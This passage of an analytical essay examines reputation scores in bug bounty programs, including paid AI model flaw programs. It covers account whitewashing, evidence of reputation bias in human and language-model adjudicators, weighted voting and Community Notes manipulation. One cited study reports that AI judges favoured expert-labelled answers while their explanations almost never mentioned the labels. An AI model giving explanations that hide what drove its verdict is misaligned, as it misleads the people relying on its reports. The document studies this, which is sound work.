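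The harm a gate does also depends on the quality of the reports it blocks. When 5% of reports are genuine, a gate that turns away 100 typical ones loses about five real flaws. At 16%, roughly curl's confirmed rate in April, it loses 16. Gates based on track records made most sense during the flood of invented reports, and they block more real flaws as AI tools improve. Once most reports are accurate, programs lack people to assess and fix the flaws, and turning away unknown submitters no longer removes mainly junk.

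### Dropping a bad name

A reputation score only deters people who can't easily escape it by whitewashing, which means abandoning an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. On HackerOne, someone with four reports closed as not applicable has 80 points and a Signal of −5. A new account has 100 points and no Signal, so that person would have a better score after starting over.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analyzed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, people repeatedly meet strangers and can cooperate or cheat. If new names are free, the community can't treat a known cheat any worse than a newcomer, because the cheat would just take a new name. The only way to punish cheating is therefore to treat all newcomers badly until they have proved themselves. This is unfair to honest newcomers and wastes opportunities to cooperate, but Friedman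 and Resnick showed that no other arrangement does substantially better when names are free.

When Node.js first required a Signal of 1.0, it exempted new researchers. Someone with a Signal of −5 couldn't submit, but could open another account and send at least four reports before HackerOne calculated a Signal for it. Node.js ended the exemption within weeks, on February 19, without saying whether whitewashing was the reason. The change removed the incentive to start over on HackerOne, but honest newcomers now have to earn their first score somewhere else, as Friedman and Resnick's argument predicts.

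Bugcrowd found that some submitters used several accounts to get around bans or spread out their reports. A rule that counts bad reports per account does little to stop them. Bugcrowd requires an identity check after ten invalid reports. Before it extended the check to everyone in its managed programs, a person with 20 accounts could have sent nine invalid reports from each, 180 in total, without triggering it.

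Friedman and Resnick considered two remedies. The first is to charge for new names, which deters whitewashers but also keeps out people who can't or won't pay. The second is to give each person a single name that they can't replace, issued by an intermediary that doesn't reveal who is behind it. HackerOne's rule of one verified profile per person comes close to the second. It runs the check through an outside firm, and programs can't review or waive it. A submitter can still use a handle with the program but can't discard it and return with a clean record.

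If identity checks stop banned spammers from returning under new accounts (whitewashing), programs have less reason to distrust newcomers. An unscored account in a paid HackerOne program would now probably belong to someone new to the platform, and the program could safely give that person more leeway than before. Strict Signal requirements also address whitewashing, so a program that uses both puts two burdens on honest newcomers to solve the same problem.

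The identity checks don't cover unpaid programs, so they presumably don't protect curl. A person with a bad record on HackerOne can also start again on Bugcrowd unless the platforms share information. The checks burden some submitters more than others. HackerOne makes no exceptions for people whose identity documents its vendor doesn't support, and submitters under 18 have to ask for another method. An employee who fears retaliation may decide not to risk letting a platform hold their passport details.

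### Which rules apply to reports about AI models

Most of these rules reach AI developers through the platforms they use. Computing lists OpenAI among Bugcrowd's clients. Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity* requires an identity check for managed bounty programs, public or private, so anyone reporting a flaw to a paid OpenAI program of that kind must first identify themselves to Bugcrowd. Bugcrowd's badge could also move the report up the queue if Bugcrowd does the triage. But OpenAI's own teams sort reports to its Safety Bug Bounty, and they can order their queue as they like.

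Longpre and colleagues found that Anthropic's form on HackerOne accepted anonymous reports, but HackerOne has since introduced an identity check. Submitters to paid programs now need a verified profile, so fully anonymous reporting is possible only where there is no reward. A paid program can also set its own minimum Signal score.

Google directs reports of flaws closely linked to its AI products to a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program, which the October pause doesn't cover. Google runs that program itself, and Mozilla's 0DIN takes reports through its own form, so a HackerOne or Bugcrowd score doesn't automatically count for or against anyone in either program. This protects people with an undeserved bad score, but a skilled bug hunter may have to start without an established reputation.

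A platform score that carries over to an AI program may be a poor measure of the skill that program needs. Someone can earn a Signal of 7.0 by finding errors in website code without ever having judged whether a chatbot's medical advice is dangerous, while a doctor with that experience will usually have no Signal. An AI developer using track records would do better to keep separate ones for software vulnerabilities and model behavior, and to start everyone's record on model behavior from the same point.

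## Whether a submitter's reputation changes the verdict

Bounty platforms openly use reputation scores to decide who may submit and whose report comes first. Many submitters believe reputation also affects the verdict. Nine bug hunters interviewed for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), some with high reputations and some with low, said that people without a reputation aren't taken seriously when they report bugs. They may be right, but people whose reports are rejected have a reason to blame something other than their report. Past verdicts offer some evidence, but it is weaker than it first appears.

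### Similar reports with different verdicts

Jiangrui Zheng and colleagues looked for favoritism in *From Reviewers' Lens*, using 9,942 public reports from HackerOne. The 316 programs that received them had accepted 8,542 and rejected 1,400. Software converted each report's text into numbers representing its meaning, then searched within each vulnerability category for pairs with a similarity score of at least 0.8 out of 1. Removing duplicates and pairs with the same verdict left 259 pairs with different outcomes. Zheng and colleagues ranked the outcomes in the same order as HackerOne's points, from resolved at the top through informative and not applicable to spam.

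The submitter with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 155 pairs (59.85%), and the one with the lower reputation did in 66 (25.48%). In the other 38 (14.67%), the two had equal scores. Excluding ties, the higher-reputation submitter did better 70% of the time. If reputation and verdicts were unrelated, this figure should be close to 50%.

One pair of reports involves clickjacking, in which an attacker hides a website inside another page so that visitors click on things they can't see. Each submitter reported that a site lacked the setting that prevents this, and their short demonstrations were nearly the same. A submitter with a reputation of 8,342 reported the problem in app.outpost.co to Palo Alto Software, which fixed it. A submitter with a reputation of 44 reported it in kubernetes.io, the website of an open-source project. The adjudicator closed that report as informative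 because a hidden click couldn't change anything sensitive.

Two teams reached these verdicts about different websites. Nobody disputed that the setting was missing, only whether it mattered. Clickjacking is dangerous only if the hidden click can do some damage, such as changing a setting in the victim's account. The first address appears to belong to a web application and the second to a public information site, so both verdicts could be correct.

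### Other explanations for the gap

Many of the other pairs probably have the same weakness. When two people report the same flaw to the same program, the program normally closes the second report as a duplicate, and Zheng and colleagues removed duplicates. Most of the remaining pairs therefore probably concern different targets, often with different rules. Experienced submitters may also know which programs care about clickjacking and send their reports there, which would improve their results without any favoritism.

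A second problem is that the reputation scores came from public profiles, so they may include points that submitters earned from the verdict itself or afterwards. Suppose two newcomers with 100 points each send equally good reports, and a coin toss decides that one is resolved and the other is not applicable. Their scores become 107 and 95, before any bounty. Anyone comparing the scores later would see that the person with the higher reputation got the better outcome, although reputation played no part. One verdict can't explain a gap of 8,298 points, as in the clickjacking pair, but it could determine who ranks higher when both people have sent few reports.

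Zheng and colleagues also counted missing scores as zero. HackerOne accounts start with 100 points, so this ranks someone with no visible score below an untested newcomer. If people whose reports fail are more likely to close their accounts, counting their scores as zero would make reputation look more important than it was. Pairs with both scores missing would count as ties, which may help explain why so many submitters had identical totals.

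The sample is also unusual. Programs had accepted 86% of these public reports, whereas around a fifth of all reports were valid according to HackerOne's early figures. Most rejected reports are therefore missing, and the ones that became public may not be typical. Finally, two reports with similar text can differ in quality. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison may miss videos and attachments, which could contain the proof that persuaded one adjudicator.

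The paper describes its evidence as preliminary. The evidence shows that submitters with better reputations succeed more often, which could happen whether or not adjudicators favor well-known submitters.

### A gap that acceptance rates can explain

A second test in the same study seems to measure leniency more directly. Zheng and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model, to predict whether human adjudicators had accepted a report, and split the test reports at the median submitter reputation. Among reports the model predicted would be rejected, humans had accepted 59.26% of those from high-reputation submitters and 31.21% of those from low-reputation submitters. The researchers conclude that adjudicators are more lenient toward submitters with high reputations.

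The published percentages are precise enough to work out how many reports were in each group:

| | High reputation | Low reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and model both accepted | 891 | 742 |
| Humans accepted, model rejected | 32 | 44 |
| Humans rejected, model accepted | 50 | 111 |
| Humans and model both rejected | 22 | 97 |
| Share that humans accepted | 93% | 79% |
| Share of the model's rejections that humans accepted | 59% (32 of 54) | 31% (44 of 141) |

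These counts reproduce all the rates in the study's table and add up to its 1,989 test reports.

The important difference is between the overall acceptance rates of 93% and 79%. If humans accept nearly all reports from one group, they will also have accepted many of the few that the model rejects. To see how much this matters, suppose the model makes errors at the same rate for both groups. It rejects 4.5% of the reports that humans accepted (false negatives) and accepts 60% of those that humans rejected (false positives). Both figures lie between the model's actual rates for the two groups. If humans accept a share *a* of a group's reports, then

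share of the model's rejections that humans accepted = 0.045*a* / (0.045*a* + 0.40(1 − *a*))

Out of 1,000 high-reputation reports, humans accept about 928 and reject 72. The model rejects about 42 of the reports humans accept and 29 of those they reject, so humans accept 42 of the model's 71 rejections, or 59%. Out of 1,000 low-reputation reports, humans accept about 791 and reject 209. The model rejects about 36 of the reports humans accept and 84 of those they reject, so humans accept 36 of its 120 rejections, or 30%.

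The different acceptance rates are therefore enough to produce almost the entire gap. Rounding the error rates hardly affects the result, since the model's actual rates across the whole test set, 4.4% and 57.5%, give 57% and 28%.

The adjudicators may have accepted 93% of the high-reputation reports because those reports were better, or because they went easier on people they knew. Either would produce the same table, so the table doesn't prove that they were fair. Some difference in acceptance rates was also inevitable, since people acquire high reputations by having reports accepted.

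The study also reports that, among reports humans rejected, the model accepted 69% from high-reputation submitters and 53% from low-reputation ones. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that invalid-looking reports from well-regarded people are more likely to be accepted. But humans had rejected all of these reports. Human leniency toward well-regarded submitters would tend to lower the model's false positive rate for them, because the reports humans still rejected would be especially weak and easier for the model to recognize as invalid. A simpler explanation is that experienced submitters write convincingly even when they are wrong.

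### The benefit of the doubt at ICLR

Gaps like these are hard to interpret in scientific publishing too. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examined 10,416 papers submitted to ICLR between 2019 and 2025 with review scores close to the acceptance threshold, where an area chair decides. At equal scores, papers without an author from a top-25 institution were accepted 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often than the rest. The gap was 3.4 points when a preprint made the authors identifiable and 0.2 points when there was no preprint. The gap for 2019 to 2025 did not pass a strict test for ruling out chance, but a gap of 2.8 points in the 2026 submissions did.

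This still doesn't show that area chairs held lesser-known authors to a higher standard, because a chair may notice strengths or weaknesses that the scores miss. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore looked at how the papers fared afterward. If chairs demand more of lesser-known authors, those authors' accepted papers should later do better than similarly scored accepted papers from top institutions, and the same should be true of rejected papers. Instead, lesser-known authors' papers received fewer citations in both groups, and no other measure gave consistent evidence of a higher standard.

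That result has two limits. Citations partly reflect fame, and the test can miss chairs who use an author's institution as an accurate guide to quality. In that second case, borderline papers from both groups would turn out equally well on average, even though the chairs judged them partly by their authors, which double-blind review is supposed to prevent.

*Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines reviewers' ratings of more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. Ratings rose with the authors' institutional prestige even without a preprint, but rose faster when one was available. The rating gap between the least and most prestigious institutions was about 0.19 points wider with a preprint, on a ten-point scale. Zhao and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because authors who posted preprints also tended to come from better institutions. The effect was strongest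 near the acceptance threshold, where even a small change can reverse a decision.

An AI developer could adapt the method used by Ibrahim and colleagues by checking whether someone else's report of the same failure was accepted after the first was rejected, or by rerunning the rejected report's prompts more thoroughly. If rejected reports from unknown submitters are right more often than those from established ones, adjudicators have probably been too strict with unknown submitters. Reruns are a better measure than citations because a submitter's fame doesn't affect them, though they can't settle disputes about severity. Showing the submitter's name to only some adjudicators, chosen at random, would be a more reliable test.

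### Language models as adjudicators

The same question arises for automated adjudicators, such as HackerOne's AI agents. It is easier to study in them because a model with no memory can judge the same text thousands of times under different names.

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on ten recent papers from the journal *PNAS*. The study invented authors by combining 40 names with four universities: Harvard, Stanford and a little-known public university in each one's state. It also tested every paper without an author. The model answered five prompts as an editor or reviewer, producing 402,500 responses.

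As a reviewer, the model recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often when the paper had a named author, about a quarter of the average rejection rate of 6.7%. Papers from the little-known universities had a rejection rate 0.5 points higher than those from Harvard and Stanford, and their quality scores were about 1% lower from the editor and 0.6% lower from the reviewer. The lower editor scores appeared in all three scientific fields and remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The effect on rejections was less certain. Gender and race had small effects on average, but women did worse relative to men at the little-known universities than at Harvard and Stanford.

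These effects are small, but *PNAS* had already published all ten papers, so few were close to being rejected. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter at least as much for doubtful submissions. They tested only one model, released in July 2024, and had no human reviewers judge the same papers.

University prestige is also a poor substitute for a record of accepted reports. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) used a closer substitute, publication history. It tested nine models on 252 ICLR papers, telling them that an author had either 100 publications in leading venues or none. Every model gave the author with 100 publications a higher rating in at least a fifth of comparisons and rarely did the opposite.

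The results also show that a model's final ratings can hide a preference. In comparisons of accepted papers under strong and weak universities, the small model Ministral 8B gave the same whole-number rating 94% of the time. But the probabilities it assigned to the possible ratings favored the strong university in 69% of comparisons and the weak one in 27%. This matters if a developer uses those probabilities to rank reports in a queue.

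The effect persists in more recent models. Zhao and colleagues gave five models from Anthropic and OpenAI 600 ICLR papers and described the author as either a less established researcher or a well-known one with more than 100,000 citations. All except GPT-5.6 Sol rated the same paper 0.2 to 0.6 points higher on a ten-point scale when the author was described as well known. The average gap remained whether the models saw only the abstract or the full paper.

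Other studies found no effect. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two open-weight models on 165 ICLR papers with prestigious, obscure or hidden affiliations. The average scores differed by less than 0.1 points. But the models also gave almost the same scores to papers that humans had rated 3.4 and 6.8, and with an ordinary prompt they found only 12% of the errors Alharbi had planted. Affiliation may have had little effect on the scores for the same reason that quality did. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), which studied finance papers, concluded that authors' characteristics did not explain the information in a model's scores, even though the model could read their names.

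### Judging code by its author

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, ran an experiment closer to bug hunting. They asked eight models whether pieces of code were safe or vulnerable, varying only the description of the programmer. One version credited the code to a long-time contributor with thousands of accepted changes, and the other to a first-time contributor whose previous work another project had rejected. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model called code vulnerable when it was credited to the first-time contributor.

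| Model | Vulnerable code | Safe code (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +46 | +45 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +26 | +24 |
| Llama 4 | +21 | +19 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +17 | +20 |
| Qwen3 Coder | +11 | +7 |
| GPT 5.2 | +1 | −3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 |

The five open-weight models became more suspicious of the newcomer's code but no better at distinguishing vulnerable code from safe code. The effect was about twice as large for flaws that require reasoning about how a program behaves as for flaws with a recognizable pattern. This resembles the contrast between questions of policy or severity and failures that an adjudicator can reproduce. But the experiment concerns trust in the person who wrote the code, and trust in someone who reports a flaw would have the opposite effect on the verdict.

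Names can change a model's verdicts even when their average effect is close to zero. In another comparison, Shahriar and colleagues credited the code to either a senior security engineer or a new junior developer. Claude missed 12 vulnerabilities only when the engineer was named and 15 others only when the junior developer was, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. A developer that tests its adjudicator should therefore count how many individual verdicts change, as well as looking at the average.

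A model's explanation of its verdict may discuss only the evidence, but that doesn't show that the submitter's name had no influence. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six models to choose between two answers and explain their choice, then swapped the labels that supposedly showed where the answers came from. The models tended to prefer answers labeled as coming from an expert, followed by those from a human, an AI and an unknown source, but their explanations almost never mentioned these labels.

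### Hiding a name from a model

Howell and colleagues argue that a developer can, in principle, mechanically hide submitters' names from a model adjudicator and verify that they are hidden, because the model sees only the text it receives. A human adjudicator may remember a handle from last month, recognize a technique or look up the submitter's profile. A model without memory or internet access can only recognize the technique. The developer can also save the exact input and check it for names later.

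Hiding a submitter's identity is harder when the model has tools. An agent that can browse the web could look up an account name it finds in a screenshot. A system that retrieves similar past reports, like the one Zheng and colleagues built to improve GPT-5's verdicts, could return names or earlier verdicts on the same person's work. The developer has to remove identifying details from the retrieved material as well as the new report, and block access to submitters' profiles.

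Replacing the name with "anonymous" could also put a report at a disadvantage. In the experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues, answers from an "unknown" source ranked last. GPT-4o-mini recommended rejection more often for papers with no author listed than for papers with one. If some reports have names and others don't, a model may judge the unnamed ones more harshly. It is safer to remove the name field from every report before the model sees it.

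Even then, the model may recognize the work. GPT-4o-mini correctly named who wrote six of the ten *PNAS* papers. The published versions appeared after its training data ended, but preprints and news coverage had already linked the work to its authors. Howell and colleagues had to reword the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify them. A model could identify the submitter of a publicly posted jailbreak in the same way.

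Less prominent people may be no harder to identify. When Gloire and Mitra had a model narrow five possible authors down to about two, the true author remained on the list 54% of the time for the most senior authors and 52% for the most junior. But they asked the model to guess, so the results don't show that a model identifies authors unprompted while judging their work, or that identifying them changes its verdict.

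A submitter's writing can also influence the verdict after their name is removed. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) found that language models make systematic errors about the severity of bug bounty reports when they rely on the submitter's account. In a small case study, putting the reports into a fixed structure and leaving out the exploit reduced the error by about a third. Experienced submitters probably know better than newcomers how to make a flaw sound serious. If a flaw report lists its evidence separately, the model can assess that evidence before reading the argument about harm.

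A model trained on past verdicts can also learn any favoritism they contain. If adjudicators were lenient toward established submitters, the model might learn to favor their vocabulary and layout, even if the training data included no names. Swapping names would not reveal this bias, because the writing would stay the same. To avoid it, the developer would need to train the model on verdicts from adjudicators who didn't know who sent the reports and who tested the claims instead of trusting the write-up.

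## Votes weighted by reputation

Reputation weighting can apply to adjudicators as well as submitters. When several people or AI models vote on a report, the organizer can record how often each of them was right and give more weight to the better ones. If every vote counts equally, a specialist who is nearly always right has no more influence than someone who does little better than chance. But weighting only helps if the organizer knows who is usually right, and often the only evidence is how the other adjudicators voted.

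### The best weights for independent votes

Suppose each adjudicator votes on whether a report is valid and is right with probability *p*, whatever the true answer. Valid and invalid are equally likely beforehand, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that if the votes are independent and each *p* is known, no rule is more accurate than a weighted majority vote. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) states the weights as

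weight = log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

*Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms* (2015) credits Shapley and Grofman (1984) with the same formula.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. An adjudicator who is right 90% of the time votes "valid" on 90% of valid reports and 10% of invalid ones, so a "valid" vote from them multiplies the odds that the report is valid by 9. The same vote from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Independent votes each multiply the odds, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A vote's weight is therefore the natural logarithm of its multiplier, which is 2.20 for the first adjudicator and 0.41 for the second.

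If the 90% adjudicator votes one way and five 60% adjudicators vote the other way, the five lose because their combined weight of 2.03 is less than the expert's. The expert is then only 54% likely to be right, and a sixth opponent with 60% accuracy would reverse the result. Over many reports, this panel of six is right 90% of the time with the best weights and 77% of the time with equal votes, if a coin toss settles ties. But with the best weights, the five weaker adjudicators can never outvote the expert, so asking the expert alone would give the same verdicts and save the others' time.

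### When the assumptions fail

Independence is the easiest assumption to break, especially with AI models. Suppose a panel consists of a person who is right 90% of the time and three copies of a model that is right 80% of the time. Each copy has a weight of 1.39, so together they outvote the person by 4.16 to 2.20. If the copies always give the same answer, they should count as one vote with a weight of 1.39. Counting that vote three times lowers the panel's accuracy from 90% to 80%. People's votes can also stop being independent, for example if they see each other's votes or all defer to the same well-known submitter.

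*Elements of Game Theory* (2015) reports that these weights also performed best in experiments where the votes were only partly independent. This suggests that the weights can tolerate mild dependence between votes, but it doesn't show that they work when several voters are copies of one model.

The theorem also assumes that the organizer knows each adjudicator's true accuracy. An adjudicator who has been right ten times out of ten has an observed accuracy of 100%, which gives an infinite weight. A common fix is to add one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary mistake to the record. The estimated accuracy is then 11/12, or 92%, which gives a weight of 2.40.

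A single accuracy figure can also hide two very different error rates. When GPT-5 judged past HackerOne reports, for example, the odds that a report was valid rose by a factor of only about 1.3 if the model accepted it, but fell by a factor of about 3 if the model rejected it. An organizer should therefore give the model's rejections much more weight than its acceptances.

Unequal stakes and base rates are easier to handle. With *A* as the loss from accepting a false report and *D* as the loss from dismissing a true one, the panel should accept a report if

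weights for − weights against + log(prior odds) > log(*A*/*D*)

If one report in ten is valid, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and their logarithm is −2.20, which exactly cancels one expert's vote in favor. If a wrongful dismissal is nine times as bad as a wrongful acceptance, the threshold for acceptance falls by 2.20, and the expert's vote again decides the outcome.

No adjustment helps if there is no correct answer, as may happen when a policy is vague. Then *p* measures only how often an adjudicator agrees with whoever settles such disputes.

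### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Organizers rarely have a list of correct verdicts against which to score adjudicators. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the correct answers and each person's error rates together, using only the votes. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, place it at the start of a long line of similar methods. For flaw reports, it would work like this:

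1. Give each report a provisional probability of being valid, equal to the share of adjudicators who voted for it.
2. Treat those probabilities as if they were the answers. For each adjudicator, estimate how often they accept valid reports and how often they accept invalid ones. Also estimate the base rate.
3. Use Bayes' rule with these rates to recalculate each report's probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

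The method works well when people make different mistakes, because careful adjudicators then agree with one another more often than chance would explain, while those who guess do not. When most people make the same mistake, their agreement gives their votes more weight.

Suppose adjudicators A, B and C vote on ten reports. They correctly agree on six. The other four describe a subtle failure that only C recognizes, so C votes "valid" while A and B vote "invalid". The table uses a simplified version of the method, with one accuracy figure per person and even prior odds.

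| | Accuracy of A and B | Accuracy of C | Probability that the disputed reports are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | – | – | 33% |
| After one pass | 87% | 73% | 6% |
| After two passes | 97% | 62% | 0.2% |
| Truth | 60% | 100% | 100% |

A and B gain weight by agreeing with a consensus that consists mostly of their own votes. Their extra weight makes the consensus look more certain, which raises their estimated accuracy further. C, the only adjudicator who got everything right, ends up with the lowest weight. A better formula can't solve this, because the votes would look the same if C had been wrong about all four reports.

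Outside evidence can overcome a mistaken majority. If the developer reruns two of the disputed prompts many times and confirms both failures, those two answers become fixed. The same calculation then puts the probability that the other two failures are real at 46% after one pass and 59% after two, and it keeps rising towards certainty. Confirming only one of the four would not have overcome the majority. An organizer who wants to weight votes should therefore rerun the prompts from some reports where a lone adjudicator disagreed with the rest.

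The company Fortytwo uses known answers in a similar way for AI models. In its system, models rank one another's responses, and models with better reputations have more influence. *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes test tasks that a model must pass before it can join. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the system scored 85.90%, compared with 68.69% for a simple majority vote among the same models. Weighting can't account for the whole improvement, since the system also replaced votes with pairwise comparisons and written reasons. Reputation in this system also depends partly on agreement with the consensus, which brings back some of the circularity.

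### How raters earn influence on Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses reputation among voters on a large scale. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if it has the status "Helpful".

Twitter, now X, announced in 2022 that new contributors start with a Rating Impact of zero and can write notes once it reaches five. According to the company, as quoted by Social Media Today, a contributor's impact rises when a note they rated early later reaches the status they chose, and falls when the note reaches the opposite status.

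A separate score decides whose ratings count in the final calculation. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* defines it as

(*s* − 10*h*)/*t*

where *t* is the number of eligible ratings a person has made, *s* is how many matched the final status, and *h* is how many notes the person rated helpful that others overwhelmingly marked as harassment or abuse. Someone with 9 matches out of 12 scores 0.75. A single harassing note rated helpful would bring that down to −0.08.

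Contributors need at least ten ratings and a score of 0.66 before their votes count in a second round of scoring, and those who write notes must also meet standards for their own notes. This filter is much cruder than the theorem's weights, since it excludes a rater who matches the outcome 65% of the time but admits raters at both 67% and 99%.

The score counts only ratings made in a note's first 48 hours and, generally, before its status is known. Otherwise people could improve their records by agreeing with settled results. The rule prevents copying, but a rater can still do well by predicting what others will say. A developer that scores adjudicators should likewise at least count only votes cast before the verdict.

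### Agreement between opposing sides

Until March 2022, a simple majority decided whether a note was helpful. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, document the switch to a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It models each rating, from 0 for not helpful to 1 for helpful, as

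rating ≈ overall average + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, without asking about their politics. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gaming Consensus* that scoring a note amounts to fitting a line through its ratings, plotted on a graph with the raters' viewpoints along the bottom. The line's slope shows which side the note appeals to, and its height at the neutral midpoint is the note's score.

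Suppose 1,000 raters at a viewpoint of +0.5 all call a note helpful, while 20 raters at −0.5 all call it unhelpful. The line fitted to these ratings rises from 0 at −0.5 to 1 at +0.5, so its height in the middle is 0.5. Subtracting typical values of 0.17 for the overall average and 0.17 for the raters' generosity leaves a score of 0.16, far below the required 0.40. Another 9,000 supporters at +0.5 would not move the line. If the 20 opponents had also found the note helpful, the score would have been 0.66. The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero, and a separate rule requires at least four helpful ratings from each side.

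Because of this caution, few notes are published, about one in ten according to Laprevotte's *Needs More Ratings* (2026). The pull towards zero works like adding nine ratings of zero to every note, so a note whose adjusted ratings average 0.60 needs 18 of them to reach 0.40, and one that averages 0.50 needs 36. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of the algorithm, a third of the nearly 530,000 unpublished notes that met every other main requirement had high enough averages but too few ratings. A lukewarm supporting vote can even move a note back below the threshold, because it adds more to the number of ratings than to their total.

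### How groups can still distort the result

Bloc voting can still make a note lose its "Helpful" status. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note had reached "Helpful" status about three hours after someone proposed it and lost that status about a day later. The timing suggests that the campaign worked but doesn't prove it.

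Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated raters, so they knew which notes deserved to appear. Some of the raters were saboteurs who deliberately marked helpful notes as unhelpful. The accuracy filter removed most of the saboteurs when there were few of them. Once they made up about 12% of all raters, it stopped working and no helpful notes were published. By then the saboteurs had shifted the consensus so far that the filter no longer counted them as inaccurate. Adjudicator C lost their weight because of the same problem. When the saboteurs targeted only one side's notes, about 20% were enough to suppress all of that side's notes without affecting the others. The exact thresholds depend on the simulated population.

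Bridging also infers people's viewpoints from their own ratings, so coordinated accounts can pretend to disagree. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, estimated that fewer than ten such ratings could lift up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. Their estimate covers only the core algorithm, not X's other defenses. In response, X began scoring each note a second time, using only ratings it had asked contributors to provide. If the two scores differ too much, the note doesn't appear. An attacker can't choose which notes X asks about, so if X invited 1% of contributors to rate each note, the attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts.

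Goyal and colleagues propose going beyond the pass-or-fail filter by giving each rater an individual weight. Raters gain weight if their ratings follow the notes' estimated quality after the algorithm removes the effect of viewpoint. The lowest 1% of raters would have less than half the usual influence, and the highest 1% about one and a half times as much. On 45 million ratings from 2024, the weighted version needed 26 to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy, measured as agreement with each version's own later estimates. A version that was consistently wrong could still do well on this measure. In simulations with known answers, though, the weights brought scores closer to the truth.

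They also tried giving more weight to raters whose votes were easiest to predict, which favored the most partisan raters. Consistency is therefore a poor substitute for accuracy. An adjudicator who rejects nearly every report would also be consistent, whether or not the rejections were correct.

A developer could not use this algorithm unchanged for flaw reports. It needs many people to rate overlapping sets of notes before it can place them on a scale, and the DEF CON panel was small. Flaw reports may also divide people along several lines, such as security against policy or company staff against outsiders. X uses only one such line "to avoid overfitting", according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026).

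A developer could still use the basic idea by requiring at least one employee and one outside expert to agree before it dismisses a serious report. It would also have to decide what happens when they disagree. X can leave a disputed note unpublished indefinitely, and 88% of notes in the data used by Selvam and colleagues were still waiting for more ratings. A developer that leaves a report of a dangerous flaw unresolved indefinitely has in effect dismissed the report.

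### Splitting one vote into many

Any weighting rule also has to withstand people who open extra accounts. When one actor operates many accounts to gain influence or escape limits, security researchers call it a Sybil attack. Müller, Penzkofer and colleagues (2020), in *On Fairness in Voting Consensus Protocols*, studied networks of computers that vote, each with some amount of reputation *m*. They compared the influence *v* of one account with that of two accounts sharing the same reputation. Splitting never pays if

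*v*(*m*) ≥ *v*(*xm*) + *v*((1 − *x*)*m*)

for every way of dividing *m*, where *x* is the share that goes to the first account. Merging never pays if the inequality runs the other way. A rule that rewards neither must make the two sides equal, which requires influence to be proportional to reputation. The table shows what happens to someone with 100 points under different rules.

| Influence of an account | One account with 100 points | Four accounts with 25 points each | What pays |
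|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to points | 100 | 100 | Neither |
| Square of points | 10,000 | 2,500 | Merging |
| Square root of points | 10 | 20 | Splitting |
| Points, capped at 25 | 25 | 100 | Splitting |
| One vote per account | 1 | 4 | Splitting |

When influence is proportional to reputation, a few accounts can end up in control. *Fast Probabilistic Consensus with Weighted Votes* (2020) examined a cryptocurrency network with more than 100,000 addresses, where the top 100 held 60% of the funds. Capping each account's influence can help, but unless the organizer checks identities, dishonest experts can get around the cap by using several accounts, and only honest ones will be limited.

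Fairness also depends on how the organizer applies the weights. Müller and colleagues proved that a network can be fair if it draws voters at random, with chances proportional to their reputation, and then counts their votes equally. If it gives every account the same chance and weights the votes afterwards, no set of weights is fair for every panel size. With a panel of one, for example, the voter drawn decides the result whatever their weight, so a second account nearly doubles its owner's chance of deciding. A developer choosing adjudicators from a large pool could therefore use reputation in the draw and give each panelist an equal vote.

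The proof assumes that splitting an account divides a fixed amount of reputation, but reputation based on accuracy can be duplicated. If someone runs the same 90% accurate model under ten names, each account can earn a weight of 2.20, for a total of 22. The best weights for honest, independent adjudicators therefore let anyone who can copy an adjudicator gain extra voting weight.

Awarding points for each correct verdict would remove most of that advantage, because ten accounts splitting the same work would earn the same total as one. But it would also reward volume, as HackerOne's Reputation score does. An organizer that wants to weight votes by accuracy has to make sure each person, or each underlying model, votes only once.

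## How early reputations become entrenched

Reputation weighting treats a person's record as a measure of merit, but the record also depends on how many of their reports reviewers checked, and how carefully. People with good records tend to get more of that attention. A reputation becomes entrenched when an early lead sustains itself regardless of the person's later merit. In the clearest case, two equally able people end up with very different reputations because one started first. A large gap doesn't prove entrenchment, since a submitter with 200 valid reports may be better than one with five. To separate luck from merit, researchers need to study cases in which the head start was unearned.

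### Two equals and an urn

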